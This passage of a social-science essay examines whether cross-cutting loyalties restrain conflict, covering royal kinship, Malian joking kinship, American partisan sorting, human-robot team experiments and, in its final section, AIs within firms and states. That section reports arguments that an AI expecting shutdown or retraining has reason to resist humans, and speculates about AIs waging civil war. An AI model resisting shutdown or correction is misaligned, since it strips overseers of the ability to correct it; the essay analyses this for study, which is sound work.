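During the crisis, Wilhelm and Nicholas exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky". On 29 July, after a message from Wilhelm, Nicholas called off the general mobilization of his army, but his generals and foreign minister persuaded him to order it again the next day. So a family tie briefly restrained a ruler who could give the order. On 1 August, Wilhelm wanted to send his forces against Russia but not France, but the chief of his general staff told him it was too late to change the plan. Alliances also brought in states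 outside the family. The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and Russia's ally France was a republic.

If the decline of royal power explains why kinship did not prevent war in 1914, kinship should have mattered less as monarchs lost control. Benzell and Cooke report a smaller effect after 1800 than before (0.173 compared with 0.268), but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. By their figures, a typical death added about 2.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of war before 1800, when pairs of states were at war in roughly 5 per cent of years. After 1800 it added about 0.8 points, but the rate of war had fallen to 1.4 per cent, so the effect was if anything larger relative to how common war was. Monarchs lost most of their power well after 1800, so a later dividing line would make a better test.

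Blank, Dincecco and Zhukov (2017) found that Europe's early parliamentary regimes fought significantly more wars than its absolute monarchies between 1200 and 1800. One possible reason is that fewer of the people deciding whether to go to war had relatives on the other side.

### Ties between states

Few rulers since 1918 have had relatives in power abroad, and research on more recent wars has looked at ties between states instead. Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2015), in *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system*, studied trade, democracy and shared membership of international organizations. They took these from Immanuel Kant, who proposed a similar combination in 1795 as a way to bring about peace. Their measure, Kantian fractionalization, shows how far states divide into cliques with strong ties among their members and weak ties to everyone else.

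A simple version uses only trade. Suppose six states form two groups of three, and each state trades only with the other two in its group. All the links are then inside the groups. If the links were placed at random, about half would be, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each state also trades with one state in the other group, six of the nine links are inside the groups and the score falls to 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17.

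The full measure combines all three networks and is higher when a state belongs to the same clique in each, so it comes close to measuring reinforcing cleavages worldwide.

In the study's 2014 preprint, fractionalization from 1949 to 2000 had a correlation of 0.69 with the rate of new violent disputes between states in the following year. Fractionalization helped predict conflict up to seven years ahead, but conflict did not help predict later fractionalization. Trade and shared organizations accounted for most of the measure, while democracy contributed very little. Grabmeier (2015), in *'Democratic peace' may not prevent international conflict*, reports that the model was 47 per cent better than the standard one at predicting the level of conflict five and ten years ahead.

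This is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the royal deaths. The study measures the whole world once a year, so it has only about fifty observations, and both fractionalization and conflict changed steadily over time. The number of states also grew from 72 to 191, which raised the number of possible pairs from 2,556 to 18,145. Many new states were far apart and had little reason to fight, so the rate of conflict per pair could have fallen even if trade and shared organizations had no effect. The disputes also ranged from skirmishes to full-scale wars, so a lower rate need not mean fewer major wars.

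Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov's *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* (2019), a later study covering 1970 to 1990, had mixed results. It found less conflict between states that voted and spoke alike at the United Nations, but that may only mean that states on good terms agree more. Belonging to the same group of states linked by agreements on science, fisheries, telecommunications, commodities or military matters made no clear difference. Without a control for shared borders, states in the same group were more likely to fight, probably because neighbours have more to cooperate on and also more to fight over.

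States that belonged to several of these cooperating groups were also more likely to see conflict, the opposite of what one would expect if such states acted as go-betweens. But many of the agreements covered matters such as fisheries and telecommunications, and the officials who handle those rarely have a say in whether their country goes to war.

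## Divided loyalties in Malian and American voters

Coser's claim about divided loyalty is about individuals, so researchers can test it on individuals. They can give a voter a reason to favour a candidate from another ethnic group, or ask people whether their friends disagree with them about politics, and see whether they behave differently. This avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries. But these studies measure votes, feelings and ratings of other people, which are very different from killing.

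### Joking cousins in Mali

Mali has many ethnic groups, but ethnicity is a poor predictor of how Malians vote, and their parties don't form along ethnic lines. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, attributed this partly to joking kinship, which Malians call cousinage. Families with certain surnames formed alliances long ago, and people with those names still treat each other as cousins. A Keita and a Coulibaly who meet may exchange standard jokes even if they are strangers. The Keita are Malinké and the Coulibaly are Bambara, so this alliance crosses an ethnic line. Other alliances join families within one ethnic group.

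A Malian surname therefore gives away two things, a person's ethnic group and their joking cousins. The experiment used this. Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, published the design and the predictions before he had seen the main data, which makes it harder to suspect that he chose the predictions to fit the results. He and Harrison filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech. They then approached people in every neighbourhood of Bamako, the capital, and asked for their names and ethnic groups. Each person watched the speech on a portable player with headphones, after hearing a surname for the politician that the researchers had picked at random from a list suited to that person. For a Malinké named Keita, the possibilities included these:

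| | Joking cousin | Not a joking cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Same ethnic group | Sissoko | Diané |
| Different ethnic group | Coulibaly | Diallo |

Some participants heard no surname, and others heard their own, to check whether voters simply like politicians who share their name. Participants then rated the speech and the politician's competence, likeability and intelligence, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him. Because the speech was the same for everyone and the choice of surname was random, a consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the surname.

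The main difficulty was working out who counts as whose cousin. In a trial with 169 people, participants chose from more than 14 ethnic groups and identified the politician's group correctly 75 per cent of the time, but they often mistook cousins for non-cousins or the reverse. Such mistakes would have hidden a real effect, because people can't respond to a tie they don't notice. After a second trial with 47 people, Dunning and Harrison revised their list of more than 200 surnames to keep only cousins whom nearly everyone recognizes.

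In their 2009 working paper of the same title, Dunning and Harrison reported that voters found a politician's promises more credible when they shared an ethnic group or a cousinage tie with the politician. Because the two ties cut across each other, neither became the main basis for choosing a candidate.

The experiment is some of the cleanest evidence for the thesis, since nobody in it chose the tie. But the tie seems to have worked more through trust than through divided loyalties. Malians apparently expect a joking cousin to keep his word. The same expectation affects land purchases in and around Bamako, where many plots have no secure title. World Bank researchers surveyed over a thousand people and found that respondents preferred to buy such land from joking cousins because they thought the plots would be safer.

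### Whether joking kinship can explain Malian elections

A preference in an experiment is not yet an explanation of a national pattern. Suppose a voter has to choose between a candidate from her own ethnic group and one from another, that each candidate has the same chance *c* of being her joking cousin, and that the two chances are independent. Cousinage pulls her away from her own group's candidate only if the other one is her cousin and her own group's is not. The chance of that is

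c × (1 − c)

This is at most 0.25, when *c* is one half. So even if cousinage mattered as much as ethnicity and nothing else mattered, at least three quarters of voters would lean towards their own group's candidate. Ethnicity would then predict the vote quite well.

This rough calculation suggests that cousinage is only part of the explanation. Politicians may also contribute, because a candidate whose promises sound credible to his cousins in other ethnic groups has a reason to campaign among those groups, and a party that appeals to only one group gives up votes it could have won. Malians may also care less about ethnicity to begin with. In May 2025 the survey network Afrobarometer reported that Malians put their national identity above their ethnic one.

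The size of the groups may matter too. Dunning describes how the political scientist Daniel Posner compared the Chewa and the Tumbuka, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. Colonial administrators drew the border without regard to who lived where, and the cultural differences between the two peoples are much the same on each side. Yet Chewas and Tumbukas were more likely to object to marrying each other or voting for each other's candidates in Malawi than in Zambia. Posner argues that each group is large enough in Malawi to be worth mobilizing on its own, while in much bigger Zambia they need each other as part of an eastern bloc. If he is right, shifting alliances can produce goodwill between two groups without joking cousins, and Mali's voters might behave much as they do for similar reasons.

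The experiment did not test whether cousinage reduces violence. Participants heard a speech on standard campaign themes, in a peaceful city, and lost nothing by rating a member of another group highly. Two years after the article appeared, Tuareg rebels and Islamists seized northern Mali, and militias in the centre of the country later massacred villagers because of their ethnicity. These events show that ethnic killing can occur even where ethnic voting is weak, but they don't refute Dunning and Harrison, who were explaining votes. Researchers could test the effect on violence directly by examining whether fighters spared their joking cousins, or whether villages with many cousinage ties between them fought less.

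In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches ran survey experiments with 2,700 people in Kyrgyzstan between September 2010 and January 2011, a few months after deadly fighting between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks. They argue that the nature of a country's cleavages affects how people respond when politicians offer them an alliance, and that politics can quickly change those cleavages. As with Selway's surveys, though, the violence may have affected people's answers.

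### Americans whose identities line up

In the United States, the political scientist Lilliana Mason has studied what happens when cross-cutting identities disappear, a process she calls social sorting. Democrats and Republicans increasingly differ in religion, class and where they live, so you can guess a good deal about a person from their party. A white evangelical conservative Republican is well sorted, while an evangelical Democrat has cross-cutting identities.

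Mason's 2015 article "I Disrespectfully Agree" used the American National Election Studies, a long series of voter surveys, to separate people's positions on issues from how closely their party and ideological identities match. Partisan bias, activism and anger had all grown, partly because these identities had become more aligned, although people's positions on issues had not moved apart to the same degree. The title refers to the finding that Americans can agree on many issues and still dislike each other.

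In *A cross-cutting calm*, Mason (2016) ran an experiment in which members of a national panel read messages that threatened or reassured their party or their policy goals, then reported their emotions. Her measure of sorting covered party, ideology, religion and race, and accounted for how strongly people felt attached to each group. Well-sorted people reacted with more anger to threats and more enthusiasm to reassurance than people with cross-cutting identities did. In her later book, according to the Hoover Institution's *Do Partisans Hate Each Other More Than Ever?*, sorting produced a stronger emotional response than party identity alone, and both mattered more than extreme views on issues. People with cross-cutting identities were also less hostile to the other party.

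Because Mason could randomize the messages but not people's religion or race, her experiment shows that sorted and unsorted people respond differently to the same threat without showing why. An evangelical Democrat may be calmer because she has something in common with Republicans, or because she never cared much about politics and so never aligned her party with her other identities.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of sorting has made voters more hostile to the other party. According to *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a preprint, earlier studies lack comparable measures over time of how closely voters' social characteristics and opinions align with party, and some conflate the two. The distinction matters for Coser's thesis. If hostility grew because people's opinions aligned with party, restoring religious or racial variety to each party might do little to reduce it.

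Evidence about where people live supports the same conclusion as Mason's, but it is weaker. Among the 2,355 respondents to a 2016 election survey analyzed in *Geographic Sorting and Affective Polarization*, those with more supporters of the other party in their county were less hostile on average, after controls for party, policy views and demographics. Some of this difference may arise because people who strongly dislike the other party choose to live elsewhere.

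### Friends who disagree

Mason measured identities, but a person with cross-cutting identities, such as an evangelical Democrat, may not know any Republicans. The American political scientist Diana Mutz instead asked people whom they talked to about politics and how much they disagreed with each person.

*The People's Choice*, a study of the 1940 presidential election, found that voters under conflicting pressures made up their minds late. Researchers then spent years looking for these pressures in combinations of categories, such as being both Catholic and a businessman, but most had given up by the late 1970s because they kept failing to find the effects. Mutz thought they had measured the wrong thing, since a Catholic businessman feels no pressure from Catholic Democrats if he never discusses politics with one. Selway's index has the same weakness because it also relies on combinations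 of categories.

*The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz 2002) used two national surveys, one from the 1992 election and one from 1996 that covered 780 people and over 1,700 of the people they talked to. In both, people whose companions disagreed with them more were less likely to vote or intend to vote. In the 1992 survey, they also took part less in other ways, such as giving money or putting up signs, and decided later whom to support. These patterns held after Mutz controlled for interest in politics and strength of party loyalty.

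She considered two reasons. People who hear both sides might become ambivalent, or they might know their own minds but not want to upset their friends. To measure ambivalence, she took the average strength of a person's feelings about two candidates and subtracted the difference between them. If *a* and *b* are the ratings and 5 is neutral, then

ambivalence = (|a − 5| + |b − 5|) / 2 − |a − b|

Someone who rates both candidates 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 is highly ambivalent and gets an ambivalence score of 4. Someone who rates both 5 is only indifferent and scores 0, while someone who rates one 9 and the other 1 scores −4.

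Ambivalent people did take part less, but in most of Mutz's comparisons this explained only a little of the effect of having friends who disagree. Disagreement in the network discouraged voting and increased ambivalence mainly among people who said they avoided political talk because it causes arguments or makes enemies. Together, ambivalence and conflict avoidance explained almost all of the effect.

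The people in the middle seem to have held back mostly out of tact. Coser's divided loyalty suggests a person who sees some justice on both sides, but many of Mutz's respondents may have been as partisan as anyone else and simply kept quiet. Their silence may be enough to keep the peace while the friendships last, but it offers less protection once they end. Yugoslavs who stopped discussing politics to keep their friends were silent in much the same way.

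Mutz (2002), in *Cross-Cutting Social Networks*, reported that people who heard opposing views were more tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they disliked. A laboratory experiment that varied the views people heard supported the idea that hearing the other side causes some of this tolerance.

### What changed between 1996 and 2020

Mutz repeated the 1996 survey before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order. Mutz (2025), in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, found that Americans were still talking to political opponents, contrary to what most observers expected. The average number of people with whom they discussed politics rose from 1.66 to 2.01. Nearly all the growth came from people who agreed with them, and the number of opponents hardly changed. The share who could name nobody they discussed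 politics with fell from 24 to 13 per cent.

Tolerance fell by about 9 per cent over the same period. Mutz also asked people to give reasons for their own positions and for the other side's. The gap between the two counts more than doubled, mostly because people could give many more reasons for their own positions.

When she split the networks into allies, opponents and neutrals, the number of allies mattered most. People with more like-minded companions were less tolerant and more likely to vote. Having more opponents to talk to made much less difference than she had assumed in 2002, and she wrote that her earlier emphasis on them "appears to have been misplaced".

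In Mutz's data, ties across the main cleavage survived almost intact while tolerance fell, because ties on the same side multiplied. Someone with one opponent and one ally to talk to has a balanced circle, and two more allies can unbalance it without a quarrel or a lost friend. This is awkward for anyone who wants to calm a society by adding ties across its main cleavage. But the finding fits Coser's condition that people should give only a part of themselves to each group. Mutz suggests that people might do better to talk about politics less.

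Mutz acknowledges that two surveys taken 24 years apart can't establish what caused what. Intolerant people may seek out allies, and much else changed in American politics between the surveys. She blames political leaders who stopped upholding democratic norms more than she blames ordinary citizens.

### Who is left to act

If people with ties to both sides withdraw from politics, people without such ties will make up a larger share of those who take part. How much this matters depends on how many participants a conflict requires.

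Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and 30 per cent of those with only like-minded friends campaign for a party, compared with 10 per cent of those whose friends have mixed views. These rates are invented, and the gap is probably wider than the real one. If nobody has mixed friends, there are 300 campaigners. If half the town has mixed friends, 50 of them campaign, as do 150 of the others, so three quarters of the campaigners have only like-minded friends. If 800 people have mixed friends, 80 of them campaign, as do 60 of the other 200.

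As cross-cutting ties spread, the number of one-sided campaigners falls from 300 to 150 to 60, even though the least divided people are overrepresented among those who campaign. Mixed friendships should therefore still restrain conflict that needs many participants, such as an election or a mass rebellion. They help much less when a small armed group is enough, as it was in Prijedor.

Withdrawal also removes possible peacemakers, because mediators have to act and Mutz's cross-pressured Americans preferred not to. The Tonga with relatives on both sides of a killing did act, probably because they could not escape the dispute, whereas an American who dislikes arguing with her brother-in-law can change the subject. Ties to both sides may produce mediators only when the quarrel is harder on the people in the middle than speaking up would be.

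Mutz herself warns that high participation is no protection if people meet only their own side. She cites Sheri Berman's work on Weimar Germany, where associational life was very active but ran mostly within social groups instead of across them. Hitler drew support from these associations more than from isolated individuals.

### Crossed categories in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of a second group membership by assigning people to one during an experiment. In 1978, Jean-Claude Deschamps and Willem Doise had schoolchildren do simple tasks and judge how well the others had done. When the only groups were boys and girls, the children favoured their own sex. When the researchers also divided them into a red group and a blue group, each with both boys and girls, this bias disappeared.

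Later experiments often gave less encouraging results. Lynn Urban and Norman Miller combined many of them in a 1998 meta-analysis, *A Theoretical Analysis of Crossed Categorization Effects*. The usual pattern was additive, meaning that people rated those who shared both group memberships with them highest, those who shared one lower, and those who shared neither lowest.

Suppose the effects of the two memberships are additive, so that residents of the two towns of 100 people give one extra point to anyone of their own ethnic group and one to anyone of their own religion. In the town where ethnicity and religion coincide, residents rate their own ethnic group two points above the other. In the evenly mixed town, half of each ethnic group shares their religion, so religion adds half a point to the average rating of both groups and the gap shrinks to one point. The gap would also be one point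 if nobody had any religion. On this model, a cross-cutting membership avoids the bias that a reinforcing one adds, but it removes none of the original ethnic bias. To reduce that bias, the second membership has to make people care less about the first, as it did among Deschamps and Doise's children.

The model also explains why people who are outsiders on both counts are rated lowest: they share nothing with the person judging them that could offset either difference. In the evenly mixed town, each resident still has 25 such neighbours, half as many as in the divided town, but rates them as low as residents of the divided town rate the other side. If a quarrel in the mixed town turned violent, these neighbours would be the obvious targets.

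Sometimes one category dominates and the other hardly counts. Urban and Miller found that this depended on how important each category was to the people judging. In 1993, Miles Hewstone and colleagues found that religion strongly affected how Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh rated other people, while shared nationality did much less to bridge the difference. Few adults have a second membership that competes with their religion as easily as a red or blue badge can compete with being a boy or a girl during an afternoon in a classroom.

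According to Urban and Miller, people who were in a good mood, or who knew something personal about a partial outsider, tended to treat that person more like one of their own. Unpleasant feelings tended to have the opposite effect. This is discouraging for the thesis, because it means shared membership counts least among people who are already frightened or angry.

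## People and machines in the same team or nation

Experiments on crossed categories can include machines as well as people. If you have a robot on your team and a person on the other team, team membership cuts across the division between humans and machines. If people care more about whether someone is on their team than whether that teammate is human, working together might draw them towards machines. Most of the evidence comes from short games, and it covers only how humans treat machines.

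### Robot teammates and human opponents

In 2017 the psychologist Marlena Fraune, with Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith, had two teams of two humans and two robots compete against each other. Players could assign each other blasts of noise, and they gave louder blasts to human opponents to spare their robot teammates. Fraune repeated the experiment with different robots and 81 students in New Mexico (*Our Robots, Our Team*, 2020).

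The teams competed to guess the prices of items such as couches and watches. After each round, one member of the winning team chose how loud a blast each of the eight players would hear. The volumes supposedly ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of 5, and no two players could get the same volume. Even a participant who chose the lowest volumes possible had to give someone 115 decibels, close to the 120 that a chart listed as the threshold of pain. The experimenter said that noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for humans. In fact, a computer simulated the other players' moves, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

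Participants gave human teammates the softest noise blasts, followed by robot teammates, human opponents and robot opponents. Volume depended more on a player's team than on whether the player was human or robot. Team accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in volume that the other factors left unexplained, and being human or robot accounted for 18 per cent. The two effects added together, as they usually do when psychologists cross categories among humans.

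The participants spared their robot teammates even though they rated the robots' capacity for feeling at 3.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.46 for human opponents. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the averages are clear.) They didn't like the robots noticeably more than the opponents, but they felt more like part of a group with them, and those who found their robot teammates more useful gave them softer blasts. They favoured robot teammates over human opponents even when the robots were converted vacuum cleaners that only beeped.

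Players could not choose equal volumes, so the experiment shows whom people spare when somebody has to suffer. It doesn't show that they would hurt a human for a robot's sake if they could avoid hurting anyone. Participants may also have been retaliating, since the computer made opponents' blasts louder on average, but this is a less serious worry because participants in an earlier experiment favoured their teammates before hearing any blasts.

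Other work has also found that team membership matters. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (2021) measured emotional reactions to a competitive game in four experiments with 361 people. Participants' empathy, and their pleasure at others' misfortune, depended on a player's team, not on whether the player was a human or a robot.

This is less encouraging for Coser's thesis than it looks. The conflict in Fraune's game was between teams, so the cross-cutting tie was being human, which people shared with some of their opponents, and it protected those opponents only a little. In a conflict between humans and machines, the cross-cutting tie would be membership in the same team, and it might be just as weak.

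### When there is no other team

Fraune's robots were useful against a rival. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied groups that had no rival. In each round, three players had two minutes to split 12 points among themselves, and any two could agree on a split without the third. The same three played ten rounds and were paid real money for one round. The 2,234 participants saw each opponent labelled as human or AI but did not know their own label. All of the participants were human, so any difference in earnings between the labels came from how people responded to the labels.

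In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned about £0.73 a round and "human" players about £0.88. When "human" players faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The earnings gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when only one was, and it showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

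Worse terms explained more of this gap than exclusion did. "AI" players were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for "human" players, but they received less when they were included, even in deals that all three players accepted. This bears on the mechanism of shifting alliances, because needing a partner led people to deal with an AI but not to treat it as an equal.

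The results are compatible with Fraune's. People treat a robot better for being on their team when there is a second team. If everyone belongs to the same group, membership gives no one an advantage, and the difference between human and machine is one of the few remaining grounds for discrimination. People in a firm might therefore side with its AIs against a competitor but still give them the worst terms in any bargain within the firm.

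The penalty was similar whether groups read that each AI was acting on behalf of a human (£0.148 a round) or alone (£0.160). If people had cared about the person behind the AI, the penalty should have been smaller in the first case, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

Labels seem to matter less when people can't see who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants got only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole. The group's behaviour predicted how much they cooperated, but the AI label did not. Participants considered the AI fair, trustworthy and part of the team, but more of a tool than a teammate, and most would not have blamed it for a failure.

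### A face from the same country

Nationality lasts longer than membership of a team marked by coloured armbands. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, recruited 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan to play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 2 and the other got 7. A player therefore got 2 points fewer in a round by cooperating, whatever the partner did.

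Participants believed their partner was either another person or an autonomous machine, but it was always the same script, which defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. Each partner had a virtual face that looked either typically American or typically Japanese, and this face was the only indication of shared nationality.

When the face was from the other country, people cooperated with supposed humans in 41 per cent of rounds and with machines in 34 per cent. This effect was small, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation. When the face was from their own country, people treated humans and machines almost identically. De Melo and Terada concluded that a shared culture can offset the bias against machines.

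That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because they analysed the two cases separately and did not report a test of whether the gaps differed. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the gaps differed by about one and a half standard errors, and researchers usually want two. Part of the gap also arose because people were unusually cooperative with foreign humans, tending to cooperate with them more than with compatriots when the faces showed no emotion.

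Displayed emotion had a larger effect. Some faces smiled after both players cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the participant. Others smiled after exploiting the participant and showed regret when both had cooperated. People cooperated in about 45 per cent of rounds with the first kind and 29 per cent with the second, whichever country the face came from. With the first kind, they made no clear distinction between humans and machines even when the face was foreign. (The paper prints some much larger effect sizes for emotion, but they look like misprints. The averages imply that it explained about 4 per cent of the variation.)

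The script followed the same rule whatever expression its face showed. A designer could therefore get people to cooperate with a machine by giving it a regretful expression, without making it any less likely to exploit them. The ties that restrained people in earlier cases, such as a marriage into another clan or an unsecured debt to a trader, were much harder to fake.

De Melo and Terada found no difference between Japanese and American participants, but this result may not have held up. The 2025 article *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* also compares the two countries and, as its title indicates, reaches a different conclusion. Japanese people are not necessarily fonder of machines. The article cites a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea had more exposure to robots than people in Western countries but viewed them less positively.

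### Colleagues who may also be rivals

The stakes in all these games were low. De Melo and Terada's participants played for tickets in a $30 lottery, and Godazgar and colleagues' for a bonus that averaged less than £1. The games also lasted only minutes, and the machines either followed a script or did not exist. A language model that has worked with someone for a year and can discuss what it is doing might inspire more loyalty or more suspicion than a beeping robot.

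None of the games tested loyalty under threat. The closest evidence comes from research, cited by Fraune, in which squads of soldiers that had bonded with their bomb-disposal robots hesitated to send them into danger. Their reluctance is stronger evidence of loyalty than a softer noise blast, because the soldiers had a real reason to use the robots. But nobody suspected the robots of belonging to the enemy. In Bosnia, friendships came under strain when people began to see their friends' whole nationality as a danger, and no experiment has put a human and a machine colleague in a comparable position.

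At work, an AI colleague may also be a competitor. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that 85 per cent of Americans in a 2017 Pew survey favoured policies that would limit robots to hazardous duties. It also describes how Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel used European surveys to examine growing wariness of machines in the workplace, particularly among blue-collar workers. These surveys predate today's language models, so they are a poor guide to how office workers regard an AI that drafts their reports.

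People may take rivalry with machines less personally than rivalry with other people. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported experiments in which participants found being replaced by a robot less threatening to their identity than being replaced by another person. That might soften replaced workers' resentment of the machine, but they would still lose their wages.

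### How robots can unite humans

The experiments so far concern machines that people deal with directly, but machines may also change how humans see each other. Psychologists have found that people are less prejudiced against members of another group when they think of both groups as parts of a larger one. Humanity is the largest such group, but people seldom think about belonging to it, perhaps because they rarely meet anyone outside it. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, proposed that robots could make people notice that they belong to it.

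The six studies included 3,312 people in total. In one, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, their manager or their child's spouse. Half also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In another study, participants handed out bonuses in an imaginary community. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers when everyone in the community was human, and $1.29 less when some of the workers were robots.

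Jackson and colleagues combined the studies and found that thinking about robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If people who had been thinking about robots were randomly paired with people who hadn't, the first person would be less prejudiced in about 57 per cent of pairs.

A feeling of common humanity is only one possible explanation. Another is that an immigrant may seem like a better son-in-law to people who have imagined a robot in the role. The two studies that measured closeness to humanity don't show which explanation is right. In one, participants who wrote about robots identified with more human groups but were no less prejudiced overall. In the other, prejudice did fall, but participants had been asked in the text about robots to consider how they might feel about other humans, which strongly hinted at the expected answer.

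If the finding is right, it has a worrying side for the thesis, because thinking about robots made differences of race and religion matter less by drawing attention to the difference between humans and machines. The same psychologists' newspaper article, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), aptly compares the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which the people of Earth unite in order to fight attacking aliens.

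Rivalries between countries or firms could provide the crosscutting conflicts that Coser relied on, if each side had machines that its humans needed. If becoming more conscious of being human made people care less about those rivalries, fewer conflicts would cut across the division between humans and machines. Something similar happened in the United States when slavery displaced tariffs and banking as the main issue. However, Jackson and colleagues did not measure whether people became more hostile to robots, so this part of the argument is a guess.

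Real automation may also have the opposite effect. In their data from 37 countries, Jackson and colleagues found that prejudice rose more where automation had been fastest, partly because unemployment rose too. They suggest that people feel closer to other humans when they see robots as a distinct group, as they might with humanoids in a factory. When people see automation only as an economic change, as they might with self-checkout machines in a supermarket, they may compete harder with each other for the remaining jobs and blame immigrants if they don't get them.

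## Whether AIs inside firms and states would restrain conflict with humans

If two rival firms each employ 60 humans and 40 AIs, employer and kind (human or AI) cross-cut completely, and Selway's index is 1. Coser's thesis implies that a world of such firms, or of states with the same mix, is less likely to split into human and AI camps than a world in which AIs work apart from people. This inference rests on evidence about humans, and AIs may differ from them in ways that affect it.

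### What the index leaves out

Rank could also divide these 200 workers. Suppose each firm has ten managers, all human. Most of the humans, like the AIs, aren't managers, so the index for kind and rank is 0.73, about the world average for language and religion. But the index counts only who holds which post now, so it leaves out the chance of promotion, which a human clerk has and an AI may not.

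The law divides humans from AIs much more sharply. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law, AIs are the property of the companies that make them and have neither rights nor duties. Company leaders decide what happens to them. A firm can dismiss a human, but it can't own her or rewrite her goals. Ownership, legal standing and the risk of shutdown or retraining all separate the human workers from the AIs, just as kind does, so each has an index of 0 with kind. Mixing humans and AIs across firms has to counteract all of these divisions.

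In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein suggests that AIs and humans might relate to each other like "two ethnic groups occupying the same country". He thinks existing states may well enslave AIs, which would give the AIs a strong reason to start a civil war. Stable rankings between human groups may have prevented civil wars because people at the bottom lacked the means to fight. AIs that write a firm's software and run its accounts might lack money, but they would have skills, so a ranking of humans above AIs may be less stable than the rankings between human groups were.

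It is also unclear what counts as one AI, a question that comes up in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Suppose two firms each employ 100 humans, and one runs 100 copies of an AI model while the other runs 900. If each copy counts as a worker, the index for employer and kind is 0.6. If each firm's copies count as a single worker, the index is 1. Researchers will have to settle this before they can measure how well AIs are mixed into society, and the right answer may depend on whether copies act together.

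### A stake in the firm's fate

Divided loyalty can restrain an AI only if the AI loses something when the humans it works with lose. A human employee has wages, friends and a reputation to protect, but an AI whose owner may replace it next month might have nothing comparable.

Salib and Goldstein think this makes conflict likely. A company would prefer an AI that shares 80 per cent of its goals to one that shares 40 per cent, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain the second. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, whatever its goals are, because it can't achieve them after a shutdown. The company then has a reason to act first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

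Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, much as corporations can. Humans could then pay AIs in computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and a war would end the trading. War is also wasteful. If it destroyed 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better under any agreement that gave each more than 40 per cent.

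Guive Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs with property would be more reluctant to revolt. Matthew Barnett argues in his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI with legal protection could negotiate openly instead of hiding its goals.

Salib and Goldstein's model has two players, humans and AIs, and explains why they might not fight, whereas Coser's thesis is about why two such camps might never form. A contract could help prevent both the fighting and the division into camps. If the humans in one firm owe an AI a year's computing power, the AI has a reason to protect those particular humans, even from other AIs. This debt is much like the unsecured debts between Hindu and Muslim traders in Calicut. It probably has the same limit, since it restrains the AI only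 while the AI can't seize the computing power or make its own.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a simple promise not to switch AIs off would work, because humans would be tempted to break it as AIs grew more capable, and the AIs would know this. They also think it would be dangerous to give AIs rights to privacy, unsupervised copying or self-improvement. An AI could develop new abilities in private, and copying is so easy that AIs could soon outnumber humans. These are good reasons, but each right that only humans have adds another cleavage that coincides with the division between humans and AIs. The package would therefore create ties between the two groups but leave much of that division in place.

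A developer could also try to train an AI to be loyal to its firm. The AI would then not need to gain anything from the firm's success to be loyal, but whoever controlled its training could remove the loyalty.

Goldstein would like each AI to identify strongly with an existing human state, partly by having political and legal rights there. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war would have an obvious border to stop at. If Coser is right, the proposals work against each other. National identity would divide AIs and tie them to humans, while an AI homeland would add territory to the divisions that already separate AIs from humans.

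### Many disputes or one

Coser's argument that many separate disputes scatter the energy of conflict applies to AIs only if they take part in such disputes. An AI that can't sue, strike or hold a contract has no way to pursue small claims, so its only real dispute with humans may be about who controls it. Coser would expect a society in that position to split over that dispute.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would help create cross-cutting ties, although they don't describe it that way. They expect AIs to make billions of contracts, and some of these would lead to disputes over late payment or faulty work. An AI's opponent might be a human one week and another AI the next. Courts could also punish AIs in proportion to their offences. An AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose, but one with property can be fined a small amount for something minor.

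But AIs may not have to spread their attention as humans do. People who are busy with three lawsuits have little time for a fourth, whereas an AI with enough computing power could run another copy of itself for each dispute. Computing power is limited, so each copy would leave less for other uses, but an extra dispute may still burden an AI far less than it would a person.

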